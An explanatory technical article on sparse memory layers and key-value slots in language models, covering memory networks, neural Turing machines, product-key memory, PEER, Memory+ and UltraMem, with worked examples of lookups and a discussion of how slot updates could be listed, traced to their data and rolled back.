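# Sparse memory layers and key-value slots for updating what a language model knows

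## What is a memory slot, and how does writing to one differ from ordinary fine-tuning?

A memory slot is one row of a table that a language model reads from as it processes text. The row holds a value, a list of numbers that feeds into the model's next computation, and a key or address that the model uses to find that value. Some researchers build these tables into a model before training, and others attach them to a trained model to correct its mistakes. In both cases, researchers can write new information to a few rows without changing the rest of the model. Ordinary fine-tuning, the usual way to teach a trained model something new, adjusts numbers that the model uses for every input, and the model often loses some of its earlier abilities.

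If an update changes only a few rows, an engineer might be able to list what changed, trace the change to its source and undo it without affecting anything else.

### Tokens, vectors and weights

A language model predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are common words or fragments of words, such as "is" or "ing", from a fixed vocabulary. In the standard design, described in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022), the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. A token's vector partway through the stack is called its hidden vector, and it is the model's working representation of that token in its context.

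Nearly all large language models are transformers, the design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard one. A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward block then processes each token's hidden vector $x$ separately, typically as

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x),$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are large matrices and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The numbers in those matrices, and in the model's other matrices, are its weights.

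Training sets a model's weights through many gradient steps. A loss $L$ measures how badly the model predicted some text, and its gradient $\nabla L$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each step moves every weight slightly against the gradient: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is all the weights and $\eta$ is the step size. Fine-tuning takes more of these steps on new text after the main training has ended.

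### Why a step on new facts can damage old ones

Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* that every weight in $W_1$ and $W_2$ takes part in processing every token, so a change to any of them can alter the model's behaviour on all future inputs. No weight is reserved for a single fact. Any resulting loss of earlier abilities or knowledge is called forgetting, or often catastrophic forgetting.

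Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, show with a little algebra when a step does harm. Let $g_I$ be the gradient on the new facts and $g_M$ the gradient on questions that the model already answers correctly. A small step on the new facts changes the loss on the old questions by approximately

$$\Delta L_M \approx -\eta \, (g_M \cdot g_I).$$

If the inner product of the two gradients is negative, the old loss goes up. Suppose a model has two weights, with gradient $g_I = (1, 2)$ on the new facts, gradient $g_M = (2, -2)$ on the old questions, and $\eta = 0.01$. The step lowers the loss on the new facts by $0.01 \times 5 = 0.05$. The inner product of the gradients is $2 - 4 = -2$, so the loss on the old questions rises by 0.02. This happens because the step decreases the second weight, which lowers the new loss but raises the old one.

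The effect is large in practice. Yang and colleagues sorted questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, by whether the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model answered them correctly, then trained it on the ones it got wrong. The model learned 168 of these and forgot 188 that it had previously got right. The forgetting was also concentrated where the formula predicts. Among the previously correct questions with a negative inner product, the model forgot 137 answers in the third with the strongest conflict and 4 in the third with the weakest.

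Some weights can cause more of the forgetting than others, though. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained models on Korean text and froze one group of weights at a time to see how much forgetting each group caused. A surprising amount came from changes to the output embeddings, the vectors with which the model scores each candidate for the next token. At every step, training pushes down the score of every token absent from the new text, and the optimiser (the rule that sets how much each weight changes) magnifies these tiny pushes. In five models of roughly 0.4 to 1.4 billion weights, freezing the part of the output embeddings with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting without reducing learning. When the new data were English instructions, whose vocabulary the models had already seen often, freezing the feed-forward blocks prevented 28% to 45%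 of the forgetting but reduced learning by 4% to 15%. Every weight matters to every input, so changing any weight risks forgetting, but we can't predict from this alone which weights will cause most of it in a given case.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) directly compares training slots with ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to models whose base design has 1.3 billion weights, then tested them on an unrelated question set, NaturalQuestions. Scores on that set fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% after LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Scores fell by 11% when the researchers trained a few hundred chosen slots at each step, for the same amount learned. Training every slot the model read while processing the new text still caused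 serious forgetting, so the choice of slots matters a good deal.

### A lookup by hand

The terms "key" and "value" for the parts of a memory slot come from attention. In attention, the model computes a query vector from its current input and compares it with a set of keys. The better a key matches, the more its value contributes to the result. Attention computes its keys and values afresh from each input. In a memory layer, which is a trainable table of slots inside a transformer, the keys and values are trained parameters that persist from one input to the next (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024, *Memory Layers at Scale*). The paper's tables have millions of slots, so each lookup uses only the $k$ slots whose keys match best, which is called a top-k read.

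Suppose a table has four slots, with vectors of two numbers, and the query is $q = (2, 1)$. Each slot's score is the inner product of its key with the query.

| Slot | Key | Value | Score for $q = (2,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, −2) | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | 3 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | (3, 3) | −2 |

With $k = 2$, the lookup keeps slots 3 and 1 and ignores the others. The softmax function turns their scores into positive weights that add up to one: raise $e$ to each score and divide by the total. Here $e^3 \approx 20.09$ and $e^2 \approx 7.39$, so slot 3 gets $20.09/27.48 \approx 0.73$ and slot 1 gets 0.27. (These softmax weights are recomputed for each query and have nothing to do with the trained weights above.) The output is the weighted sum of the two values:

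$$0.73 \times (0, 2) + 0.27 \times (4, 0) = (1.08,\ 1.46).$$

Suppose a write changes the value of slot 3 from (0, 2) to (0, 4). The same query now returns (1.08, 2.92). A different query, (−2, 1), scores highest on slots 4 and 2, so its output does not change. But the query (1, 2) reads slots 3 and 2, so its output moves from (0, 0.92) to (0, 2.39), even if that change was unintended. A write to a slot therefore affects the inputs that read the slot, which may be about different subjects.

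In a real model, a gradient step makes the change, and a mask limits which rows of the table it updates. Goyal and colleagues set the gradient to zero for every row outside a chosen set, so the optimiser changes only the chosen rows. Lin and colleagues train only the values. The toy table suggests why this is prudent, because changing one key can change which slots an unrelated query reads. For example, lengthening the key of slot 2 from (0, 1) to (0, 5) raises its score for the first query to 5, which pushes slot 1 out of the top two.

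Lin and colleagues use a table of a million slots, and each token reads 32 of them in each of four parallel lookups. They count 32,768 active parameters in that layer, against about 50 million in the feed-forward block that the table replaced. Searching a million keys for every token would be slow, so the layer uses product keys, which speed up the search by building a very large set of keys from pairs of entries in two small sets.

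### Where slots occur

Researchers have put slots in four kinds of place, and a "write" is a different operation in each.

The example above is a memory layer. Its table sits inside the transformer, in place of a feed-forward block or beside one, and writing to it changes the value vectors of a few chosen rows.

An n-gram table finds its slots without a search. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such design, Engram, which passes the last few tokens of the input through a hash, a fixed function that turns any sequence into a row number. The model fetches the matching rows and scales them according to how well they fit the context. The addresses depend only on the input tokens, so a system can work out which rows it will need before the model runs. A write changes the vectors in the rows that a given word sequence hashes to, and two different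 sequences can hash to the same row.

Model editors correct a finished model by attaching storage to it. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes GRACE, which keeps a codebook, a list of stored edits. A write either adds a key, a trained value and a deferral radius (the distance from the key within which the edit applies), or adjusts the radius of an existing entry. The original weights never change. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a side memory, which is a copy of one feed-forward matrix. A write changes numbers in the copy, and a router sends each input to the copy or to the original. The copy is a slot only in a loose sense, because an input sent there uses the whole matrix, with no top-k read. WISE keeps edits separate from the original weights but not from one another.

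External datastores sit outside the model. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) describes a nearest-neighbour language model in which each key is the vector the model computes for a stretch of text, and each value is the word that came next. A write adds an entry without any training. Other datastores hold passages of text instead of vectors.

The rows of memory layers and n-gram tables already hold information from the original training, so a write overwrites part of it. A write to a codebook or datastore mostly adds new entries.

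### What it takes to list, trace and undo an update

It is easy to call any system with rows enumerable, attributable and reversible, so each term needs a definition that an update could fail to meet.

An update is *enumerable* if someone can list every slot it changed, with the contents before and after, and nothing else changed. The list must also be short relative to the model, and its entries must be units that an auditor can examine separately. Without these two requirements, ordinary fine-tuning would qualify too, because subtracting the model saved before training from the one saved after gives a list of changes with billions of entries. An auditor can check a list by applying its changes to a copy of the model saved before the update and comparing the result with the updated model number by number. How short the list must be is a judgement call, so it is sensible to report its length.

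An update is *attributable* if each change on the list can be traced to the data that caused it. This requires a write log of which slots the update changed, what they held before, and which data caused each change. A tester can check attribution by picking a changed slot at random, asking someone who has only the model and the log to name the responsible document, and comparing the answer with a sealed record. If several documents wrote to the same slot, that person must also say how much of the change each one caused. An auditor who starts from a wrong answer and wants to find the update that produced it needs both the log and a record of which slots the model read when it gave that answer.

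An update is *reversible* if it can be removed so that the model behaves as if it had never been made, with every other update intact. Removing one chosen update this way is called a rollback. Suppose a model has received 100 updates and someone withdraws number 40. After the rollback, the model should match a second model built from the same starting point with only the other 99 updates. The two should agree on questions about the withdrawn fact, including paraphrases, on questions about each of the other 99 updates, and on ordinary text. Training involves some randomness, so two builds of the second model will differ a little, and that difference sets the tolerance for the comparison.

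Published tests are usually narrower. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) describes a method that gives every edit its own key. Its rollback test deletes a key, then checks whether the unedited model's answer returns and whether the edits whose keys remain still work. The unedited model is a fair reference when edits do not influence one another, but not if update 41 was trained on top of update 40 and came out differently as a result.

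Removing an edit is also easier than restoring what it replaced. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) tries to reverse edits made in ordinary weights and gives examples from a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. In one, an edit had changed a woman's mother tongue from Korean to French, and after the reversal the model answered Korean again. In another, an edit had changed the official language of the Timurid Empire from Persian to Portuguese, and after the reversal the model answered English. A test that only checks whether the edited answer is gone would pass both cases. The old answer can also return while some trace of the edit stays in the weights, so *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) treats "does the reversal truly remove the edit?" as a separate question from whether the remaining edits survive.

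Restoring a saved copy of the whole model from before update 40 removes that update and the 60 that came after it, so it doesn't count as a rollback either.

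## Where did addressable memory in neural networks come from?

Taylor (1959) and Steinbuch and Piske (1963) studied neural network memories that compared an input with stored vectors and worked from the nearest ones, as Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) recount in *End-To-End Memory Networks*. By 2014, though, researchers mostly handled text with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep their only record of what came before in a fixed-size vector called the state. Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014) argued in *Memory Networks* that the state was too small to remember facts accurately and mixed them together, so they gave the network a table with separate rows.

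### Slots that hold sentences and facts

The basic memory network writes in the simplest way possible. Each new sentence goes, word for word, into the next empty slot, and no older slot changes. To answer a question $x$, the model gives every stored sentence $y$ a score,

$$s(x, y) = \Phi_x(x)^\top U^\top U\, \Phi_y(y),$$

where $\Phi_x$ and $\Phi_y$ list the words in each text and $U$ is a trained matrix that turns those lists into short vectors. The model takes the best match, then searches again using the question and that match together. Weston and colleagues give the example of a story in which Joe picks up some milk, travels to the office, leaves the milk and goes to the bathroom. For the question "Where is the milk now?", the model retrieves the sentence about Joe leaving the milk, then the one about his trip to the office, and answers "office".

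"Memory Networks" tested its model on questions about stories from a small simulated world with four characters, three objects and five rooms. In the hardest setting, the memory network answered 99.9% of questions correctly. A memory network limited to one search answered 44.4% correctly, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network built to hold information for longer, answered 29.0%.

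A person can inspect nearly everything about this table, because each row is a sentence and each answer comes with the two rows that produced it. This makes it possible to trace a wrong answer to a step, and Weston and colleagues attributed the model's mistakes to the search picking the wrong statement. They also had a practical reason to store text, since a stored vector becomes outdated as training changes the matrix that produced it.

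The design also worked with 14 million stored statements, such as one recording that Milne wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*. Scoring all of them for each question was slow, so the researchers grouped words with similar vectors into 1,000 clusters and scored only the statements that shared a cluster with the question. This cut the candidates to 177,000 and lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, only from 0.82 to 0.80. Scoring only statements that shared a word with the question cut the candidates to 13,000, but F1 fell to 0.68 because the search missed answers phrased in different words. Product-key layers later addressed the same search problem for trained keys.

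Adding a fact to a memory table needs no training. *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks* (2015) describes a network that stores facts from Freebase, a large public database, and learns to answer questions from them. The paper also tests whether the network can use facts added from another collection, Reverb, without retraining.

The weakness of the 2014 design was in its training, which needed labels showing which sentences supported each answer. Sukhbaatar and colleagues removed that requirement by replacing the single best match with a softmax over all the sentences. Each sentence gets one vector $m_i$ for matching and another, $c_i$, for returning. With the question encoded as $u$, the lookup is

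$$p_i = \text{softmax}(u^\top m_i), \qquad o = \sum_i p_i c_i.$$

The model adds the retrieved vector $o$ to the query vector $u$ and searches the memory again, usually for a total of three searches. Because every step is differentiable, gradient descent can train the model from questions and answers alone.

On 20 types of synthetic story question, with 1,000 training problems for each type, the best version had a mean error of 12.4%, compared with 6.7% for the network trained with labelled support and 51.3% for an LSTM. Increasing the number of searches from one to three reduced the error from 25.8% to 13.3% in otherwise matched versions. These figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because results varied between training runs and the researchers kept the run with the lowest training error out of ten.

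Sukhbaatar and colleagues also published the weight on each sentence at each search. In one story, John takes some milk and then moves to the hallway, and the question is where the milk is. The first two searches put weights of 0.88 and 1.00 on the sentence about John taking the milk, and the third put 1.00 on the sentence about the hallway. The dataset marked those two sentences as relevant, but the model was not given the marks. A reader can follow the steps from the printed weights, at least in the examples the researchers chose to show. The softmax gives every sentence some weight, so the list of sentences behind an answer is short only if the weights are concentrated.

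The two vectors for each sentence already act as a key and a value, but both encode the same text. Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016), in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, let them encode different things. For the fact that Ridley Scott directed *Blade Runner*, the key holds the film and the relation "directed by", and the value holds "Ridley Scott". A lookup has three steps:

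1. Key hashing uses an index to find the slots whose keys share at least one word with the question, ignoring very common words.
2. Key addressing compares the question with each of those keys, giving slot $i$ the weight $p_i = \text{softmax}(q \cdot A\Phi_K(k_i))$. Here $q$ is the encoded question, $\Phi_K$ lists the features of the key and $A$ is a trained matrix.
3. Value reading returns the weighted sum $o = \sum_i p_i A\Phi_V(v_i)$, where $\Phi_V$ does the same for the value.

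The model then combines $o$ with the question, $q_2 = R(q + o)$, where $R$ is another trained matrix, and repeats the last two steps.

The researchers tested the design on about 100,000 questions about films. It answered 93.9% of the test questions correctly from a curated database and 76.2% from Wikipedia articles. A memory network that kept each key and value together as one text scored 78.5% and 69.9%. For Wikipedia, each key was a window of seven words around a name, and the value was that name or the article's title.

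When the researchers filled the slots with facts that software had extracted from Wikipedia, accuracy was only 68.3%, partly because only 56% of the extracted subject-object pairs matched the curated database. Anyone could check this mismatch by comparing the two lists, without running the network.

Deleting a fact would be harder than listing it. Miller and colleagues stored each database fact in both directions, so that the model could answer both who directed a film and what a director had made. Removing one fact therefore means finding both rows. Some film knowledge can also end up outside the table. The researchers trained a baseline with no table to map questions directly to answers, and it still got 54.4% of the test questions right. The key-value network's matrices learned from the same training questions, so deleting a fact from its table might not remove the answer.

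### Slots written while the network runs

*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) introduced the neural Turing machine, which uses a table of numbers as working memory. A network called the controller reads the input one step at a time, and at each step it also reads from and writes to the table. In the experiments, the table had 128 rows of 20 numbers, and the researchers reset it before each new sequence.

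To find a row by its content, the controller produces a key vector $k$ and a positive number $\beta$, and each row $M(i)$ gets the weight

$$w(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, K[k, M(i)])}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\, K[k, M(j)])},$$

where $K$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing in the same direction. The number $\beta$ controls how sharply the search focuses. Suppose a table has two rows with similarities of 1 and 0.5. With $\beta = 1$ their weights are 0.62 and 0.38, and with $\beta = 10$ they are 0.993 and 0.007. The controller can also shift its focus from the last row it used to a neighbouring one, which lets it step through the table in order.

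A read returns $\sum_i w(i) M(i)$. A write first erases and then adds, using an erase vector $e$ and an add vector $a$ from the controller:

$$M(i) \leftarrow M(i)\,[1 - w(i)\,e] + w(i)\,a.$$

If a memory row holds (2, 4), and the write weight is $w = 0.5$, the erase vector $e = (0.8, 0.2)$ and the add vector $a = (1, 1)$, erasing leaves (1.2, 3.6) and adding gives (1.7, 4.1). Anyone who recorded $w$, $e$ and $a$ could reverse the arithmetic and recover (2, 4). But if $w$ and an element of $e$ are both 1, the old value of that element can't be recovered this way, so a write log has to keep the row's previous contents.

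These rows have no separate key. The search compares $k$ with each row's contents, so a write that changes those contents also changes which later searches will find the row.

Graves and colleagues trained the machine to copy sequences of 1 to 20 random vectors, then gave it longer ones. It copied sequences of 30 and 50 with very few mistakes. At length 120 it wrote one vector twice, which pushed everything after it out of place. An LSTM trained on the same task failed soon after length 20. Plots of the machine's memory use during a copy showed that each write focused sharply on one row, moving to the next row each time, and that the reads later visited the same rows in the same order. The vectors it read matched the ones it had written. From these plots, the researchers wrote a few lines of pseudocode for the procedure the network seemed to have learned.

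In another task, the machine had to predict the next bit of a random sequence from statistics it gathered as it went. Plots of this kind suggested that it made one wrong prediction because the controller had read the row for a different, similar-looking context.

Inspecting the table was harder than printing out sentences, though, because a row of 20 numbers means little on its own. The researchers worked out a row's role by matching it against the inputs and the reads. In a task of recalling the next item in a list, they found that the machine stored a compressed code for each item and later searched for that code. An LSTM controller also has its own state, so the table may hold only part of the system's memory.

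Reading and writing every row at every step is slow, and training has to store a copy of the whole table for each step. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (Rae, Hunt and colleagues, 2016) introduced sparse access memory, which uses only a few rows for each read, typically 4 or 8. Each write goes either to the rows the controller has just read or to the least recently used row, which is cleared first. With a million rows, one training pass took 7 milliseconds, compared with 12 seconds for the neural Turing machine.

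To save space in training, sparse access memory records the few changes made at each step, then undoes them one by one as the gradient calculation works backwards. This record is a write log, but the newest change is undone first, so removing an early write means undoing every later one. Replaying the later writes would not fully remove the early write's effects, because the controller produced them after reading a table that contained it.

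The differentiable neural computer, which Wayne and Graves (2016) presented in *Differentiable neural computers*, links stored items by time as well as by content. Rae and colleagues built a sparse version that solved all but one of the 20 types of story question. They suggest that the neural Turing machine did worse on these questions because it had no effective way of allocating rows.

### Slots learned in training

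Language models no longer use these designs as their main architecture. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, noted that such machines are hard to train because each step adds depth to the calculation, and that searching the whole memory does not scale. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks, and their attention, which also searches by content, serves much of the same purpose as the neural Turing machine's table. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had already compared their memory to an early form of attention used in translation. Tables of stored text are still used as external datastores.

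Memory layers kept key-value lookup but changed where the values come from. A memory network's row holds a sentence that someone put there, and a neural Turing machine's row holds a vector that the controller wrote moments earlier. In a memory layer, gradient steps set the values throughout training, and text from many documents may have changed the same row. An engineer can still list which rows an update changed and by how much, but needs other methods to interpret the learned value vectors. A row also doesn't show which documents changed it. In a memory network, the stored sentence shows what was written, but a memory layer needs a separate write log, which engineers have to start keeping before the update.

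## How does a memory layer find a few slots among millions?

A memory layer reads the slots whose keys best match the query. Scoring every key was easy in the four-slot table above, but in a table of a million slots with 512 numbers per key, it would take 512 million multiplications for each token. Search indexes can speed up the lookup, but the keys change throughout training, so an index soon goes out of date. For this reason, sparse access memory had to relearn its approximate index regularly. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) avoids an index by giving the keys a structure that allows an exact search with little computation.

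### A million keys from two thousand halves

The layer stores two short lists of half-length keys, or sub-keys. Each slot's full key is one sub-key from the left list joined to one from the right list, so two lists of 1,000 sub-keys give 1,000,000 slots. The layer also cuts the query $q$ into two halves, $q_1$ and $q_2$. An inner product is a sum over positions, so the score of the slot with left sub-key $c_i$ and right sub-key $c'_j$ splits into two parts:

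$$q \cdot k_{ij} = q_1 \cdot c_i + q_2 \cdot c'_j.$$

The layer compares $q_1$ with the 1,000 left sub-keys and $q_2$ with the 1,000 right ones. After those 2,000 comparisons, it can score any slot by adding two of the results. With 512 numbers per query, the comparisons take $2{,}000 \times 256 = 512{,}000$ multiplications, a thousandth as many as the full search needs. The sub-keys also take up a thousandth of the space that full keys would.

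Adding up all million pairs would still be slow, so the layer keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring sub-keys on each side and adds up those $k \times k$ pairs. This never misses a slot in the top $k$. Suppose a slot's left sub-key is not among the $k$ highest-scoring on the left. Then at least $k$ other left sub-keys score higher. Pairing each of these with the slot's right sub-key gives at least $k$ slots that score higher than the original, so the original can't be in the top $k$. The same argument works for the right side.

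With $k = 32$, the layer adds the two scores in each of 1,024 pairs and keeps the 32 pairs with the highest sums. For $N$ slots and queries of $d$ numbers, Lample and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes on the order of $(\sqrt{N} + k^2)\,d$ operations, compared with $N d$ for a search over every slot.

This small example of the search has three sub-keys on each side and the query (2, 1, 1, 3), whose left half is (2, 1) and right half is (1, 3). Each cell represents one slot and holds the sum of its two sub-scores.

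| | Right (1, 0), score 1 | Right (0, 1), score 3 | Right (1, −1), score −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (1, 0), score 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Left (0, 1), score 1 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Left (1, 1), score 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

With $k = 2$, the layer keeps the left sub-keys (1, 1) and (1, 0) and the right sub-keys (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their four pairs score 6, 4, 5 and 3. The top two, 6 and 5, are also the top two in the whole table.

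Most memory layers run several of these searches, called heads, in parallel. In the 2019 design, each head computes its own query and has its own two lists of sub-keys, but all the heads read from the same table of values. The layer then adds up their results. A slot in a four-head layer therefore has four keys, and changing its value affects every token for which any head selects the slot.

### The first results

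Lample and colleagues trained models on 28 billion words of English news and measured perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Their main tables had 262,144 slots, and for each token the model read 32 slots in each of four heads.

A 12-layer model had a perplexity of 17.7. Replacing one of its feed-forward blocks with a memory layer lowered the perplexity to 15.6, and replacing three lowered it to 14.5. A 24-layer model with no memory layer reached only 16.0 and ran at roughly half the speed of the 12-layer model with one memory layer.

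They also compared product keys with ordinary full-length keys in a six-layer model. As the table grew from about 16,000 slots to a million, the model with full-length keys slowed from 35,000 words per second to 1,200, while the one with product keys stayed at about 36,000. Product keys also gave better predictions. With 147,000 slots, the model with product keys had a perplexity of 20.7 and used nearly all of its slots, while the one with full-length keys had a perplexity of 22.1 and used 10% of them. One plausible reason is that many slots share each sub-key, so a training step for one slot also adjusts the keys of slots that no token has read yet.

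These experiments measured only how well the models predicted news text, not whether they could answer factual questions.

### From stored vectors to tiny experts

In the 2019 layer, a slot returns the same value vector to every token that reads it, scaled by the softmax weight. *Mixture of A Million Experts* (He, 2024) replaced that vector with a very small network, so the slot's output depends on the input.

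The idea comes from mixture-of-experts models, which replace a feed-forward block with several blocks, called experts, and send each token to only one or a few of them. This adds weights without adding much computation per token. He's layer, PEER, has just over a million experts, each with a single neuron. Expert $i$ has two vectors, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and computes

$$e_i(x) = \sigma(u_i \cdot x)\, v_i,$$

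where $x$ is the token's hidden vector and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Product keys choose the experts, as they choose slots in a memory layer. An ordinary feed-forward block is a sum of exactly such terms, one for each neuron, so PEER in effect builds a small feed-forward block for each token out of 128 neurons from the shared pool.

He gave each design the same computing budget, trained models of several sizes and compared the best model of each design. At the larger budget, the perplexity on web text was 18.31 for ordinary models, 17.36 for product-key memory, 17.12 for a mixture of 128 full-sized experts and 16.45 for PEER. Product-key memory read twice as many slots per token as PEER, which made up for PEER's two vectors per slot.

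Anyone inspecting an update needs to see the changes to both $v_i$ and the extra vector $u_i$. Changing $v_i$ changes what the slot adds to the model's computation, and changing $u_i$ changes how much of it the slot adds for each input.

### Memory layers in larger models

Berges and colleagues tested memory layers in models with 134 million to 8 billion weights, designed like Meta's Llama models. In the basic version, one memory layer with about a million slots replaces the middle feed-forward block. An improved version, Memory+, replaces three feed-forward blocks with three memory layers that read from one shared table.

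Adding the table greatly increases the number of weights but barely changes the arithmetic per token. The researchers compared each memory model with an ordinary model of the same base size, and with mixture-of-experts and PEER models of similar total size. These results are for base models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. NaturalQuestions scores are the percentage of exact answers, and TriviaQA scores are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

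| Model | Total weights (billions) | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3 | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| PEER | 3.6 | 12.3 | 42.5 |
| Basic memory layer, 1 million slots | 3.4 | 9.8 | 39.5 |
| Memory+, 1 million slots | 3.4 | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| Memory+, 16 million slots | 35.6 | 20.1 | 58.7 |
| Memory+, 64 million slots | 138.7 | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens | 7 | 25.1 | 64.0 |

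The largest table brought the small model close to Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA with a tenth of the computation but about 20 times as many weights. The last fourfold increase in the table's size improved results on NaturalQuestions only slightly.

A table of 16 million slots added 64 billion weights to a model that had 8 billion. After a trillion training tokens, the model scored higher with the table than without it on TriviaQA (68.2 versus 63.6) and on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark (63.0 versus 59.7). It scored lower on MBPP, a programming test (42.2 versus 44.2). The advantage on MMLU was larger earlier in training, almost 9 points after 200 billion tokens, so the table may mainly help a model learn facts sooner.

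How Memory+ compares with a mixture-of-experts model depends heavily on that model's design. The one in the table had four experts and sent each token to one of them. *UltraMemV2* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared Memory+ with OLMoE, an open model that uses 8 of its 64 experts for each token. With the same computation and about 1.2 billion weights in total, OLMoE averaged 54.6 across nine benchmarks and Memory+ averaged 52.8. Those benchmarks mostly test reasoning and general knowledge, so this result doesn't overturn the gains on factual questions.

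Memory layers do little arithmetic, but they are hard to run quickly because they spend most of their time fetching rows from the graphics processor's memory. Berges and colleagues found that the standard software fetched less than 400 gigabytes per second, so they wrote their own, which reached 3 terabytes per second on a chip with a limit of 3.35. They still expected that making the layers efficient enough for large-scale use would take substantial engineering work.

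### The gated output

Memory+ also changes what happens after the lookup. The basic layer passes on the weighted sum of values, $y$. Memory+ first multiplies each number in $y$ by a factor that depends on the token's hidden vector $x$:

$$\text{output} = \big(y \odot \text{silu}(x^\top W_1)\big)^\top W_2.$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors position by position, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are trained matrices. The function $\text{silu}(z)$ multiplies $z$ by a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 when $z$ is large and close to 0 when $z$ is very negative.

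Suppose the lookup returns $y = (1.08, 1.46)$, as in the four-slot example, and $x^\top W_1 = (3, -3)$. The silu function turns $(3, -3)$ into $(2.86, -0.14)$, and multiplying this by $y$ elementwise gives the gated result $(3.09, -0.21)$. The first number in $y$ nearly triples and the second shrinks to near zero. For a token with $x^\top W_1 = (-3, 3)$, the first would shrink to near zero and the second would nearly triple, even if the lookup used the same slots and weights for both tokens.

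Berges and colleagues report that this kind of gate consistently improved results. The gap between the basic layer and Memory+ in the table above also reflects the extra memory layers and a different key size, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributes by itself. Lin and colleagues use the same formula, as does *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), which describes adding memory layers to an existing Qwen model.

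The gate makes the effect of a write harder to predict. Changing a value from (0, 2) to (0, 4) could have a large effect on one input and almost none on another that reads the same slot. The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ apply to everything the layer reads, so updating them would alter the effect of every slot.

### Changes to the search since 2024

In the small table above, the best slot and the second-best slot are in the same column. In any product-key table, the top two share a row or a column, because the best slot combines the best sub-key from each side and the runner-up swaps one of them for the next best. Huang, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network*, argue that this limits the variety of slots a query can reach. Their design, UltraMem, gives each row and each column several scores and combines them by multiplication, using a small trained matrix:

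$$s_{ij} = a_i^\top C\, b_j.$$

Here $a_i$ holds the scores for row $i$, $b_j$ holds the scores for column $j$, and $C$ is the trained matrix. The product-key shortcut doesn't work with this formula, so UltraMem chooses candidate rows and columns with a simpler approximation and then scores the candidates exactly. It can therefore miss a slot that belongs in the top group.

UltraMem's changes lowered validation loss by 0.092 in total, but the new search contributed only 0.008 of that. With about 21 billion weights in total, the full design scored 66.4 on TriviaQA, compared with 59.6 for a mixture-of-experts model that used two experts per token and 48.9 for product-key memory. The mixture-of-experts model did better at the smallest size. UltraMem also answered up to six times faster than the mixture-of-experts model, depending on how many requests the system handled at once.

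UltraMem also enlarges the table without storing more rows, by passing each stored row through four trained matrices to make four slots. Changing one stored row therefore changes four slots, each with its own key. A write log would need to record the stored rows, and a test for side effects would need to cover all four slots made from each row.

UltraMemV2 replaces the four matrices with one and borrows input-dependent values from PEER. It also keeps every feed-forward block and adds a memory layer beside each one. Berges and colleagues found that three memory layers worked better than six, but they removed a feed-forward block for each memory layer they added. UltraMemV2's benchmark scores kept rising up to 20 memory layers, and the paper suggests that keeping the feed-forward blocks explains the difference.

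Developers at ByteDance trained versions with up to 120 billion weights. Reading 768 slots per layer from a 60-billion-weight table worked better than reading 256 from a table twice that size. After 1.6 trillion tokens, the 60-billion-weight version scored 60.3 on one set of benchmarks, compared with 61.6 for a mixture-of-experts model of the same size. After another 250 billion tokens of higher-quality text, the 60-billion-weight version led 69.1 to 68.1. These comparisons are hard for outsiders to repeat because they relied on ByteDance's own data and models.

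Other researchers have used the same kind of table for different purposes. *MIDUS* (2025) describes a way to add layers to a trained model, using memory tables in place of copied feed-forward blocks. Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, let the layer take gradient steps on the slots it reads while the model is in use, so that it can memorise a long document while processing it. Their layer could retrieve details from texts of 128,000 tokens after training on sequences of 4,000. A write log for this design would have to record changes made during ordinary use as well as deliberate updates.

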